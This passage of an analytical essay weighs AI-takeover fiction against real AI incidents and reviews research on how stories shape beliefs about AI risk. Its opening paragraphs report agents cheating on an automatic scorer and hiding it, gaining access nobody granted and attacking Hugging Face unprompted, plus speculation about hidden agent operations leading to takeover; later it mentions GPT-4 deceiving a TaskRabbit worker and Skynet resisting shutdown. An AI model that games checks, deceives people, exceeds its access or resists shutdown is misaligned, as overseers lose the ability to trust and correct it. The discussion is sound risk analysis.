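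Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases involved single agents that edited a test or looked up an answer. In July, more than a thousand agents worked for days on general methods of cheating and of hiding it. She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could weaken the company's security, draw in newer models and gain control as staff handed over more of the work. Governments might by then depend on the same systems. This is close to the plot of *AI 2027*, except that a large group of agents takes the role of Agent-4.

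Her percentage is hard to interpret because it compares the agents' behavior with that of earlier agents, and nobody knows how far there is left to go. The remaining steps also differ in kind from those already taken. The July agents never had to stay hidden from people who were looking for them, survive being switched off, or persuade a newer model to join. Cotra would reply that they weren't trying to. They put great effort into fooling an automatic scorer and almost none into fooling investigators, and she thinks they could easily have fooled the investigators if they had cared to. She may be right, but their behavior in July isn't enough to show it.

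Those who find the resemblance superficial can point out that the behaviour has long been known as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. OpenAI recalls a program from about a decade ago that circled in a boat race collecting targets instead of finishing the course. Someone who knew that example but had never read a novel could have predicted that stronger models would cheat on harder tests, and would have guessed the motive better than most readers of science fiction. They probably wouldn't have guessed that isolated agents would form teams, or that some would give up their own runs to help.

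Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, makes a different objection in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that AI's progress only looks inevitable, as a plot does, and really results from human choices. He also thinks that models pick up behaviour from stories about AI, which would make some resemblance unsurprising. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise rejects the view of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice". He runs an AI company, so he has an interest in people believing that careful companies can manage the risk. Still, the events of July support both men, because people set the impossible tasks, left out the usual protections and failed to follow up what a colleague had seen in May.

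What AI systems have done matches the upper rows of the table much better than the lower ones. An ordinary goal led to steps that the people in charge didn't notice or understand, and then to access that nobody had granted. But the shutdown worked, and none of the endings has happened. Matches in the upper rows are also easier to find. With dozens of incidents and five plots to choose from, a reader will always find some likeness, so a fair comparison also includes the mismatches, such as the noise the agents made and the runs they gave up.

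The October incidents make it harder to explain what happened in July as the result of a badly designed hacking test. The October agents had solvable tasks and a monitor, and in the Astra case an explicit instruction to leave the monitor on. They did very little harm. An incident closer to the lower rows would involve a copy of a model running somewhere its makers couldn't reach, or agents that kept working after someone had ordered them to stop.

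## Why a convincing story is weak evidence

In 2026 AI agents did several things that novelists had imagined first. This is weak evidence that the rest of those plots will come true, because the novelists chose every event and had reasons besides accuracy for their choices. A reader could easily start to trust the rest of the plots anyway.

### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky named this mistake long before he co-wrote the Sable story. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he first used that phrase in a 2003 talk. He set out the argument in an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people asked more than half the time whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

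People can treat a film as evidence without believing it. Yudkowsky points out that nobody who had seen the *Terminator* films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in *Terminator 2*. But viewers would still ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war?" as if the invented war were a historical case from some other planet. Someone who wants to know how often dogs bite would learn little from a folder of newspaper cuttings about dog bites, and even less from a folder of made-up stories about them.

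A story can still be slight evidence of what its author believes, as Yudkowsky allows. How much it should move a reader depends on whether the author would have written something else if the facts were different. If a thriller writer would write about a murderous machine nine times out of ten whether or not real AI is dangerous, the novel is no evidence about the danger. Suppose instead that a well-informed forecaster would write about a catastrophe 60 per cent of the time if AI is dangerous and 20 per cent of the time if it is safe. The forecaster's story then triples the odds that AI is dangerous, so a reader who had put the probability at 10 per cent should raise it to 25 per cent. The reader should make this adjustment only once, however vivid the story is, and a second catastrophe story by the same forecaster would add almost nothing.

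Yudkowsky worries most that a film makes people start from one particular future. Suppose a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, and each piece of evidence rules out half of those that remain. Eight pieces leave four answers, and two more leave one, so most of the evidence is needed just to get down to four. Someone who opens with "Will AI be like *The Matrix*?" has picked one answer without that evidence, and everyone then argues about whether it is right instead of asking why anyone picked it. Saying no doesn't help much, because the discussion is still about *The Matrix*. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like the film *A.I.*, which left out every future that nobody had filmed.

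### Linda the bank teller

A detailed story also tends to seem more likely than it is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman collected the classic evidence in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Two things can't both happen more often than either one happens, because every case of both is also a case of each. People who judge the pair more probable than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

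In the best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to say whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

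Participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman asked a new group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason to read it that way. Even so, 82 per cent rated the feminist bank teller higher. When people were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent made the mistake. In a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made it too.

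Two other experiments come closer to scenario forecasts. In April 1982, one group of students gave an average chance of 2.2 per cent that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Another group gave an average chance of 3.1 per cent that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average chance of 0.14 per cent that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave an average chance of 0.47 per cent that Russia would invade Poland and the same break would follow.

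The invasion makes the break easier to believe because it supplies a cause. People can readily judge how likely a break would be after an invasion, and that high estimate seems to raise their estimate of the chance that both will happen. Novelists likewise supply causes throughout a story. Still, Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to bring out the error, so the percentages don't measure how often people make it in ordinary life, and none of the problems involved reading a novel.

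### Ten steps at 80 per cent

The extinction ending of *AI 2027* is a good example because its plot has about ten steps. China merges its AI research into one project. Its spies steal Agent-2. AIs take over most of OpenBrain's research in 2027. The company lets them think in neuralese instead of English. Agent-4 acquires goals of its own. The safety team finds the warning signs while a rival is only two months behind. The committee votes to keep using Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the officials' trust. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal. The AI they design together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

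Suppose a reader thinks each step in a story is 80 per cent likely, given that all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the whole story a 51 per cent chance if it has three steps, 33 per cent if it has five, and 11 per cent if it has ten. The longer stories will probably not happen, even though every step seemed likely to the reader. For a ten-step story to have an even chance, each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely.

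Leaving out the words "given that all the earlier ones have happened" makes the answer too low. The chance that officials will trust Agent-5 might be modest on its own, but it is much higher once they have voted to keep using the AI that built it. If two steps each have a 50 per cent chance, but the second becomes 90 per cent likely when the first happens, the chance of both is 45 per cent, not 25. A critic can therefore make any argument look hopeless by splitting it into many steps and giving each a low probability that ignores the earlier ones.

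The psychologist Steven Pinker has long objected to arguments built like this. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a passage in which he complained that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and then throw in "one dubious assumption after another". His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026) opens, under the heading "Really? Really?", with the paragraph of *AI 2027* that describes the extinction in detail. Pinker then notes that Scott Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three.

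Pinker accepts in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that AI poses real dangers, and he is right that the paragraph is very unlikely to come true. But Alexander could give it one chance in a thousand without changing his estimate, which covers every way AI might kill us.

### Many routes to one ending

Any particular account of how a man of 95 will die, such as from pneumonia after a fall in March two years from now, is almost certainly wrong. Yet he is nearly certain to die within fifteen years, because he could die in so many other ways.

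The same holds for the ten-step plot. It has an 11 per cent chance of happening, which leaves 89 per cent for all other outcomes. If 5 per cent of those outcomes also end in extinction, the total chance of extinction is about 15 per cent. If 60 per cent of them do, the total is about 64 per cent. The plot is equally unlikely in both cases, so its probability hardly helps us tell a fairly safe world from a very dangerous one.

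Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge by scenarios favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. They give too little weight to an equally probable outcome that can come about "in many unlikely ways", such as the failure of a careful plan. Someone reading *AI 2027* may therefore overestimate the chance of a disaster involving Agent-4 and underestimate the chance of other disasters.

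But this reply doesn't prove that the ending is likely. As with the Sable story, all the routes may depend on the same few hard steps. There are also many routes to a good ending, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who think the danger is serious, call "survival stories". AI might hit a technical limit, people might ban the research, alignment might work, or people might catch and disable dangerous systems in time. Extinction requires all four to fail, so here extinction is the conjunction. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of saving us, the chance that all four fail is 24 per cent. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 70 per cent. The answer is probably somewhere in between, because a company careless enough to fail at alignment would probably also be bad at catching its mistakes.

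All these percentages are invented, and they are what people really disagree about. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford mocks the habit of making up a number when keeping all the strands in your head is too vexing. His complaint is fair when a figure is given without its working. Writing out the calculation at least shows two people which strand they disagree about, which a story can't do because it follows only one.

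### What a plot needs

A plot needs somebody whose actions matter. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct without warning and without another civilisation replacing it. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than a successful defence against robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". So the danger in a thriller is usually big enough to frighten people but small enough to fight, and the hero is someone brave near the controls rather than somebody at OpenAI following up the warning from May.

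Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 171 students considered Mr P., a mild-mannered businessman with a conviction for smuggling who is under investigation again. Some students were given the possibility that he had killed an employee, and 23 per cent of them thought it more likely than his being a drug addict. Others were given the possibility that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50 per cent of them thought that more likely than drug addiction. Yet he could have killed for revenge or in self-defence, so adding the motive can only reduce the probability. Similarly, an author who gives a machine a grudge makes its takeover easier to believe, but rules out all the takeovers that happen for other reasons.

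A reader used to single, named machines such as Colossus and Sable will also ask what "the AI" wants, even when there are many AIs, as in the July incident. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Borg, the half-mechanical villains of *Star Trek*. After seeing three of them, people form a category and expect anyone with a computer connected to their brain to be cold and walk heavily.

Novels also have to end, but OpenAI's pauses didn't resolve anything. Harms thinks people want events to happen "for narratively satisfying reasons", and that each story that casually leaves out the mess adds to the problem. Someone waiting for a final battle may take its absence as proof that everything is under control.

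The hardest part of writing these stories is portraying a mind cleverer than one's own. An author can hide the machine's thinking, as Jones does when Colossus and Guardian talk too fast for anyone to follow, or spend a week on a move that the machine makes in a second. Most usefully, the author also controls the machine's opponents, so its plan works because the guards fall for it. None of these techniques shows what a real superintelligence could do. In one discussion, somebody cited the novelist Vernor Vinge as doubting that connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

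These distortions are harder to correct for because they don't all push the same way. The hero makes the machine look too easy to beat, while an author can make it look invincible by arranging for luck to favor it. A reader who lowers their estimate of the danger by a third may therefore end up further from the truth.

### The Terminator in every article

Safety campaigners have complained about *The Terminator* more than any other film. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other threats, found that in its early days every article about its work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. Emilia Javorsky, who directs one of its programmes, told Scientific American for *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that people imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", when real systems have no malevolence.

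The image may attract readers, but it is also easy for critics to attack. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, found that critics of AI risk often attacked the plots of films, and that some attributed those plots to writers who had taken care to reject them. Anyone can refute the premise of *The Matrix*, that machines farm people for electricity, because a human body produces only about as much as a potato and costs far more to keep. Eden wanted people to discuss the argument that an indifferent AI could harm people because they are in the way of something else it is pursuing.

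Both sides can therefore make the mistake Yudkowsky described. Someone who fears AI because of Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, has learned nothing about AI, and neither has someone who dismisses the fear because Skynet is silly. Yudkowsky thought that making people begin by refuting *The Terminator* was about the best way to corrupt the debate.

The campaigners are a little unfair to the film, though. According to Human Progress's *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, Skynet starts its war to prevent people from shutting it down. Avoiding shutdown is an instrumental goal, which is much closer to what researchers worry about than hatred is. The killer robots with guns mislead people more than Skynet's motive does.

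Javorsky's institute has tried to replace the image with better ones. It runs a competition for teams who invent worlds with friendly AI, and has helped to sponsor a prize for hopeful television scripts. In one entry, AI has moved all heavy industry off the planet. A story like this is no better evidence than *The Terminator*, because its author also chose the ending. A varied collection could still improve where people start their thinking, because someone who has seen ten very different futures is less likely to treat one of them as the whole question.

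### What frightening stories leave out

Some critics think nearly all of these tales, including the supposedly true ones, are about us. The science writer Amanda Gefter made the best case for this view in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026). She begins with an anecdote that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, which a host called terrifying. OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it went to the site TaskRabbit to hire a person. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had poor eyesight.

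Harari left out the people who ran the test and guided the model, which turned an experiment with a lot of human help into a story about a machine that decided to lie. Gefter calls his version "wildly misleading". Even a sceptic can find such anecdotes hard to retell accurately. Four days after Gefter's essay appeared, the magazine corrected the essay's own description of how people had guided the model.

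Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, argues that almost any AI would seek to survive as a means to its other goals. Gefter's deeper argument against this draws on the work of Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who studies how living things come to care about anything. A cell keeps making the parts it is made of. It has to let food in through its membrane without falling apart, so some things are good for it and others bad. Survival is therefore its basic concern, and its other aims grow out of that. A language model has nothing like this at stake, because nothing it says to a user makes it more or less likely to fall apart.

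Di Paolo imagines a robot that forgets a skill unless it practises, and overheats if it practises too much. Such a robot might really care about its tasks, and might ask to put one off until tomorrow. Gefter concludes that a truly autonomous AI would be less useful than today's models, and that the companies' frightening stories are "marketing copy". A story in which a chatbot considers a request and replies "Not today" is the only one that would scare her.

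The strongest answer to Gefter can accept almost everything she says about caring, because a program could protect itself without caring about anything, as ELOPe does. Cappelen and colleagues argue from instrumental convergence that AIs will tend to seek power and preserve themselves, and Bensinger and colleagues expect a superintelligence to behave as if it had goals. Neither argument requires an AI to have a cell membrane. According to *highlights from the comments on AI doom*, when one former believer in AI doom explained a change of mind online, one of the main objections from readers was that "Agents don't need survival instincts to be dangerous".

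Three months after Gefter's essay, OpenAI's agents provided an unusually good test of its argument. They had no bodies and showed little attachment to life, since some gave up their own runs to help the others. Gefter and Di Paolo could fairly say they had expected this. But many of the agents still attacked Hugging Face, and nobody had told them to. Gefter had written that there was no reason to fear AIs tricking or destroying us to avoid shutdown "unless, of course, we tell them to". The July attack wasn't about shutdown, but it does show that AIs can do serious harm without being ordered to. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had already told Gefter that AIs let loose with access to a bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

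Gefter's distinction may still matter for what people can do about the danger. A cell can't stop trying to survive without ceasing to be a cell. If an AI preserves itself only as a means to something else, its makers may be able to train it out of doing so. The incidents are also much smaller than those in the stories. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport reads the attack on Hugging Face as a sign of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". That description is accurate so far, but whether it remains accurate depends on how capable the next systems are, which neither an anecdote nor a novel can establish.

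The charge of marketing is weaker. The science writer Philip Ball also makes it in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the industry itself has imposed the story of AI extinction. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. This is good evidence that the fear isn't a sales technique, but weaker evidence that it is justified, because academics have seen the same films as everybody else, and the survey can't distinguish estimates reached by reasoning from those absorbed from fiction.

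### Harms's case for writing it anyway

Max Harms wrote *Red Heart* knowing all these objections. In an essay published the day the novel came out, he doesn't claim that fiction is good evidence, and he lists the conjunction fallacy among the reasons it works. He suggests that people have learned to trust detail because, in ordinary life, a detailed account usually comes from someone who has dealt with the real thing. Well-written fiction benefits from this trust even when readers know they are reading a novel.

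He argues that fiction is better at other things, such as holding attention. People will read 300 pages of a thriller in a weekend, and he has met many who finished *AI 2027* but would never have opened a technical paper half as long. Fiction also makes readers less defensive. *Red Heart* includes several kinds of Chinese communist, and Harms didn't need to refute them because readers don't assume that an author shares every character's opinions. An essay that gave their views at such length would have made many readers want to argue.

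A novelist can also set aside a dispute that would stop an essay. People disagree about whether today's models ever want power or only role-play wanting it, but the novelist can assume one answer and explore what follows, as physicists do in thought experiments. This is useful as long as the reader remembers that the author assumed the answer. Finally, fiction gives people an experience. A reader can learn from a definition of corrigibility that an AI should keep its principal informed, but watching Yunna report Bai's secret lets the reader feel what that would be like for everyone else in the building.

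Harms admits that nearly all these advantages, with the possible exception of lower defences, work just as well for falsehoods. He was once mortified at a party after confidently telling an important stranger that the Disney corporation doesn't own Disney World. He had read this in a science fiction novel several years earlier and forgotten that it was fiction. Psychologists have tested how far stories change beliefs, but his mistake is enough to show that readers may forget where a claim came from, even when the book was labelled as fiction. The danger is greatest on subjects where readers have no experience of their own, and nobody has experience of superintelligence.

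Harms advises authors to highlight their uncertainty inside the story. Before revealing what happens, the author draws attention to the question and gives readers a chance to think about it themselves. He claims that a skilled author can encourage people to look for the truth this way even when the author's own answer is wrong. The technique can't help where the author has no doubts, as with whatever the Disney novel got wrong by accident. But it should work better than a disclaimer at the front or the boxes beside the text of *AI 2027*, which readers can skip.

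Tversky and Kahneman found that people were less likely to judge a detailed description more probable than a general one when they were asked for counts instead of percentages. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65 per cent of students gave it the higher figure. Only 25 per cent did so when asked how many men out of 100 were in each group. A scenario writer could use the same kind of question by pausing before the committee votes on Agent-4 and asking how many of 100 such committees would carry on. A reader who has just answered 40 will find it harder to treat the committee's decision in the story as what will actually happen.

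## What experiments show about readers

We can't tell from Max Harms's mistake about Disney World how often readers take fiction for fact, or whether fiction changes what they think about AI. Psychologists and political scientists have looked for such effects in larger groups, using robot films, very short stories, headlines and pictures of the Terminator. They have mostly found small effects. None of them seems to have tested a novel about AGI.

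### Absorbed in a story

Narrative transportation is a reader's absorption in a story, which can make them lose track of their surroundings. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire right after the story ends. A common short version has six statements, such as "The narrative affected me emotionally", which readers rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

Psychologists expect readers who are absorbed in a story to change their beliefs more, because they follow the events without stopping to argue. Harms similarly wrote that fiction lowers defences. Labelling a story as fiction may protect readers from persuasion less than they think. Appel, Gabel and colleagues report in *Can fictional stories beat the congeniality bias?* that people expect a story labelled as fiction to be much less trustworthy than one labelled as fact. But when other researchers pooled earlier experiments,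 they found no evidence that the label affects how much a story changes beliefs.

A story's setting may affect readers more than its label. Comic Sands describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote a realistic text as science fiction but kept the plot and the relationships. Readers of the science fiction version felt less transported and understood the story less well. Appel, Krause and colleagues describe another experiment in *Meaning Through Fiction*. People used what they had read in stories to answer questions about the real world, but they relied less on stories with a fantastic setting. If this holds for stories about AI, readers should pick up more beliefs, including false ones, from *Avogadro Corp*, with its budgets and holiday rotas, than from a plot with boiling oceans.

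Questionnaires about absorption leave cause and effect unclear. When absorbed readers agree with a story, the absorption may have persuaded them, or they may have enjoyed the story because they already agreed with it.

### A friendly robot and a nerve agent

Appel, Krause and colleagues ran one of the few experiments to use a whole film. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. In the control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has nothing to do with robots, journalists interview a man building a time machine. The students answered questions right after watching and again about two weeks later.

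Students who saw the robot film said they had a clearer idea of what service robots could do for old people, by 1.00 point on a five-point scale at first and 0.97 two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use such a robot, by 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later. With so few students, that difference could easily have been chance, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

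The researchers nevertheless describe an indirect route from the film to greater willingness. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity was associated with 0.38 points more on a scale of how well such robots fitted the student's own outlook, and each point on that scale with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect effect of 0.30 points. Only the first number comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations among the students, and a student who already liked the idea of robots might well have scored high on all three measures.

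Appel and colleagues also point out that a film about dangerous technology might have had the opposite effect. A larger problem for anyone interested in AGI is that the students rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they had learned anything true about robots. A reader could finish a novel about a misaligned AI with a very clear but mistaken idea of alignment.

A short story can also change how people react to a real machine. In Mara and Appel's *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), 75 people met Telenoid, a humanlike robot, after reading a short story about it, a leaflet or nothing. OnFiction (2015) reports that the people who had read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the others did. The comparison with the leaflet suggests that the story had an effect that facts alone did not. But feeling at ease with a robot has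 little to do with knowing whether it is safe, and a story that made people comfortable with a badly designed machine would do them a disservice.

The experiment closest to the subject of AI risk used much shorter texts. Tabi Ward led it for her honours thesis, and *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes the results. She and her colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics. Concern rose after every story, and it rose slightly more after the single-victim versions. Participants also found these versions more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference.

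Everyone in Ward's study read about some danger from AI, so the study doesn't show how much concern would have risen among people who read about an unrelated topic. People who answer the same question before and after an alarming text can also guess which way the researchers expect them to move. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable, but it found only a small effect. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. This is mildly encouraging for novelists, although the story is about people misusing an AI rather than losing control of one.

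### Killer robots and pictures of Skynet

Ed Finn worried in the *New York Times* that stories about killer robots lead to bad decisions. Two political scientists, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, had just tested a similar claim, and they described their results in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which well-known films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the questions about films and series first, so that these would be fresh in their minds.

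Neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" made people in general more hostile to the weapons. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more hostile, and the reminder made the keenest fans more hostile still. When people explained their views in their own words, they mostly gave moral and tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill, and few mentioned science fiction.

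The fans may have opposed the weapons because of the films, or the same temperament may lead people to like dark films and distrust the military. Young and Carpenter couldn't randomly assign people to be science fiction fans. They did randomise the reminder, so its effect on fans is better evidence that the films matter, but this comes from a small part of the sample, where chance has more influence. Nobody watched anything during the experiment, so it shows the effect of recalling a film, which may differ from the effect of watching one.

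Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested whether the pictures that annoy AI safety campaigners affect support for AI. In March 2020 they showed 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some also saw pictures of the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron (the robot villain of an *Avengers* film), while others saw Siri and Alexa, friendly household robots, or no picture. Some participants also read a sentence saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems, one saying that it could end humanity, or both. All participants then rated their support for AI from 0 to 4.

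The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. The sentences had a small effect, with average support of 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. Pictures and sentences also had an effect in combination. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening one.

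Part of that gap of about half a point is probably due to chance. The experiment had 16 groups of roughly 120 people each, and the highest and lowest of 16 such groups would usually differ by about 0.3 by chance alone. A test across all the groups found more variation than chance would explain, but the combinations accounted for only about 1 per cent of the differences between people.

A picture of the Terminator above a newspaper article probably does little to turn readers against AI unless the article is frightening too. Bingaman and colleagues didn't test the campaigners' complaint that the picture makes a serious argument look silly. They collected responses more than two years before ChatGPT came out, when many participants may have had no firm opinion of AI for a picture to change.

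### What surveys of viewers can't settle

Surveys can cover years of film viewing rather than a single film. They have mostly found that people who have seen more robots in films like robots better. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* found this among 287 people who reported which of 12 films, half with good robots and half with bad, they had seen. In a survey reported in Mental Floss' *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*, 379 people aged 60 to 86 named up to three robot films. Those who named more films had warmer attitudes to robots, whatever the robots in the films were like. *The Terminator* was among the most frequently named films.

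One of the researchers said that recalling more robots "led to" more positive attitudes, but a survey like this cannot show that, because people who already like robots go to see films about them and remember them afterwards. The results also don't contradict Young and Carpenter's, because someone can be fond of robots and still not want them armed.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used a better design, questioning the same Americans more than once between March and October 2020 to see whose support for AI had changed. Following technology news predicted a change, but watching science fiction did so only in combination with how much people followed the news or talked about technology. One possible reason is that news stories help viewers decide whether HAL or a helpful film robot is the better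 guide to real AI. Questioning people repeatedly shows that the viewing came before the change, but not that it caused it. For example, people who watch a lot of science fiction may be more likely to start using AI at work, and using it might have changed their minds.

Attitudes may be the wrong thing to measure. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering, 30 before ChatGPT's release and 30 after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and then a very good one, however unlikely, and separately to say what they really expected.

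Students easily described bad futures, such as cities in flames, machine dictators and people with nothing useful to do. About a third just named a film ("Like the Matrix!") and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. Their descriptions of good futures were vague and short. A student might say that healthcare and education would be much better without describing what anyone would do all day. Vicsek and Pinter call this an imagination gap.

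Most of these students (45 of 60) said they didn't like science fiction, but they had picked up its plots anyway, as people do from jokes and pictures. They didn't take the films as forecasts, and usually said that milder versions of the same problems might be real. This fits Yudkowsky's complaint that people start from the futures they see in films, and it suggests that readers can disbelieve a story and still have trouble thinking of anything else.

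The interviews can't show that science fiction caused the gap. Disasters may just be easier to describe, because a disaster is an event, while a good society consists mostly of ordinary days. To test this, researchers could have some students read several detailed stories about good futures and see whether those students then described such futures better than students who had read something else.

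Viewers may also use films to illustrate ideas about AI that they already have from elsewhere. Dorfling (2020) found this in a master's thesis, *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence*, after questioning people who had watched *I, Robot* or *Chappie*. Their attitudes shifted after the film, but not for long.

### Do warnings of doom distract from present harms?

Critics often say that stories about extinction distract from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination by biased systems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of harm today or as a benefit. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose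 an analysis to suit the answers.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but no less concerned about present harms. Even after reading the headlines, people worried much more about bias and lost jobs than about extinction, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

This is good evidence that worrying more about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another, and there is no obvious reason novel readers would be different. But a novel takes much longer to read than a headline, so the size of the effects may not carry over. The experiments also don't address the strongest version of the complaint, which is about time rather than worry. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on biased hiring software, however concerned its members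 are about both.

Another objection is that warnings of extinction don't move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers were looking for effective messages because they want the public to demand regulation of AI.

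They offer three explanations: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They think underestimating growth makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic to many readers. They also blame Hollywood, which helps people picture an AI takeover but makes it seem like superhero fantasy. These explanations are plausible, but a ranking of messages can't show why the weakest one is weak. The ranking also compares brief messages, so it may not apply to novels, which have hundreds of pages to make a danger feel personal.

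A theme can come last in such a ranking and still change beliefs. *Paper summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment in which 500 people saw videos or articles about the existential risk of AI. Their average estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos had more effect than articles. As in Ward's study, people answered questions both before and after seeing the material, so some of the rise may come from their guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

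Real events may already have made the message test out of date. In July 2026 the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that they saw catastrophic risk as conjecture. Warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August the consultancy replaced those warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. They began to mention *2001*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and no longer treated the danger as scaremongering.

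It seems that the films had given people a picture of the danger and a real incident gave them a reason to take it seriously. But the August script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, which may have both reminded people of films and weakened an objection. Engagious ran focus groups rather than an experiment, so nobody can separate the effect of the incident from that of the admission or say how a larger sample would react.

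Another way to make a distant risk seem real is to put the reader in it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments in which some people worked with an AI on a personalised "what if" simulation, while others read an ordinary short description. The subjects were cuts to science funding and the security of satellites, not AI risk. For satellites, the simulation moved attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations more than the description did, which would put the average simulation participant above about 70 per cent of those who only read the description. For science funding, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, which would put the average simulation participant above about 56 per cent of the readers.

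One possible reason is that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If so, fiction about AI may have been most likely to change minds years ago. A reader who opened *Avogadro Corp* in 2011 probably had few opinions about AI agents, but by 2026 AI agents were widely covered in the news.

### Who picks up the book

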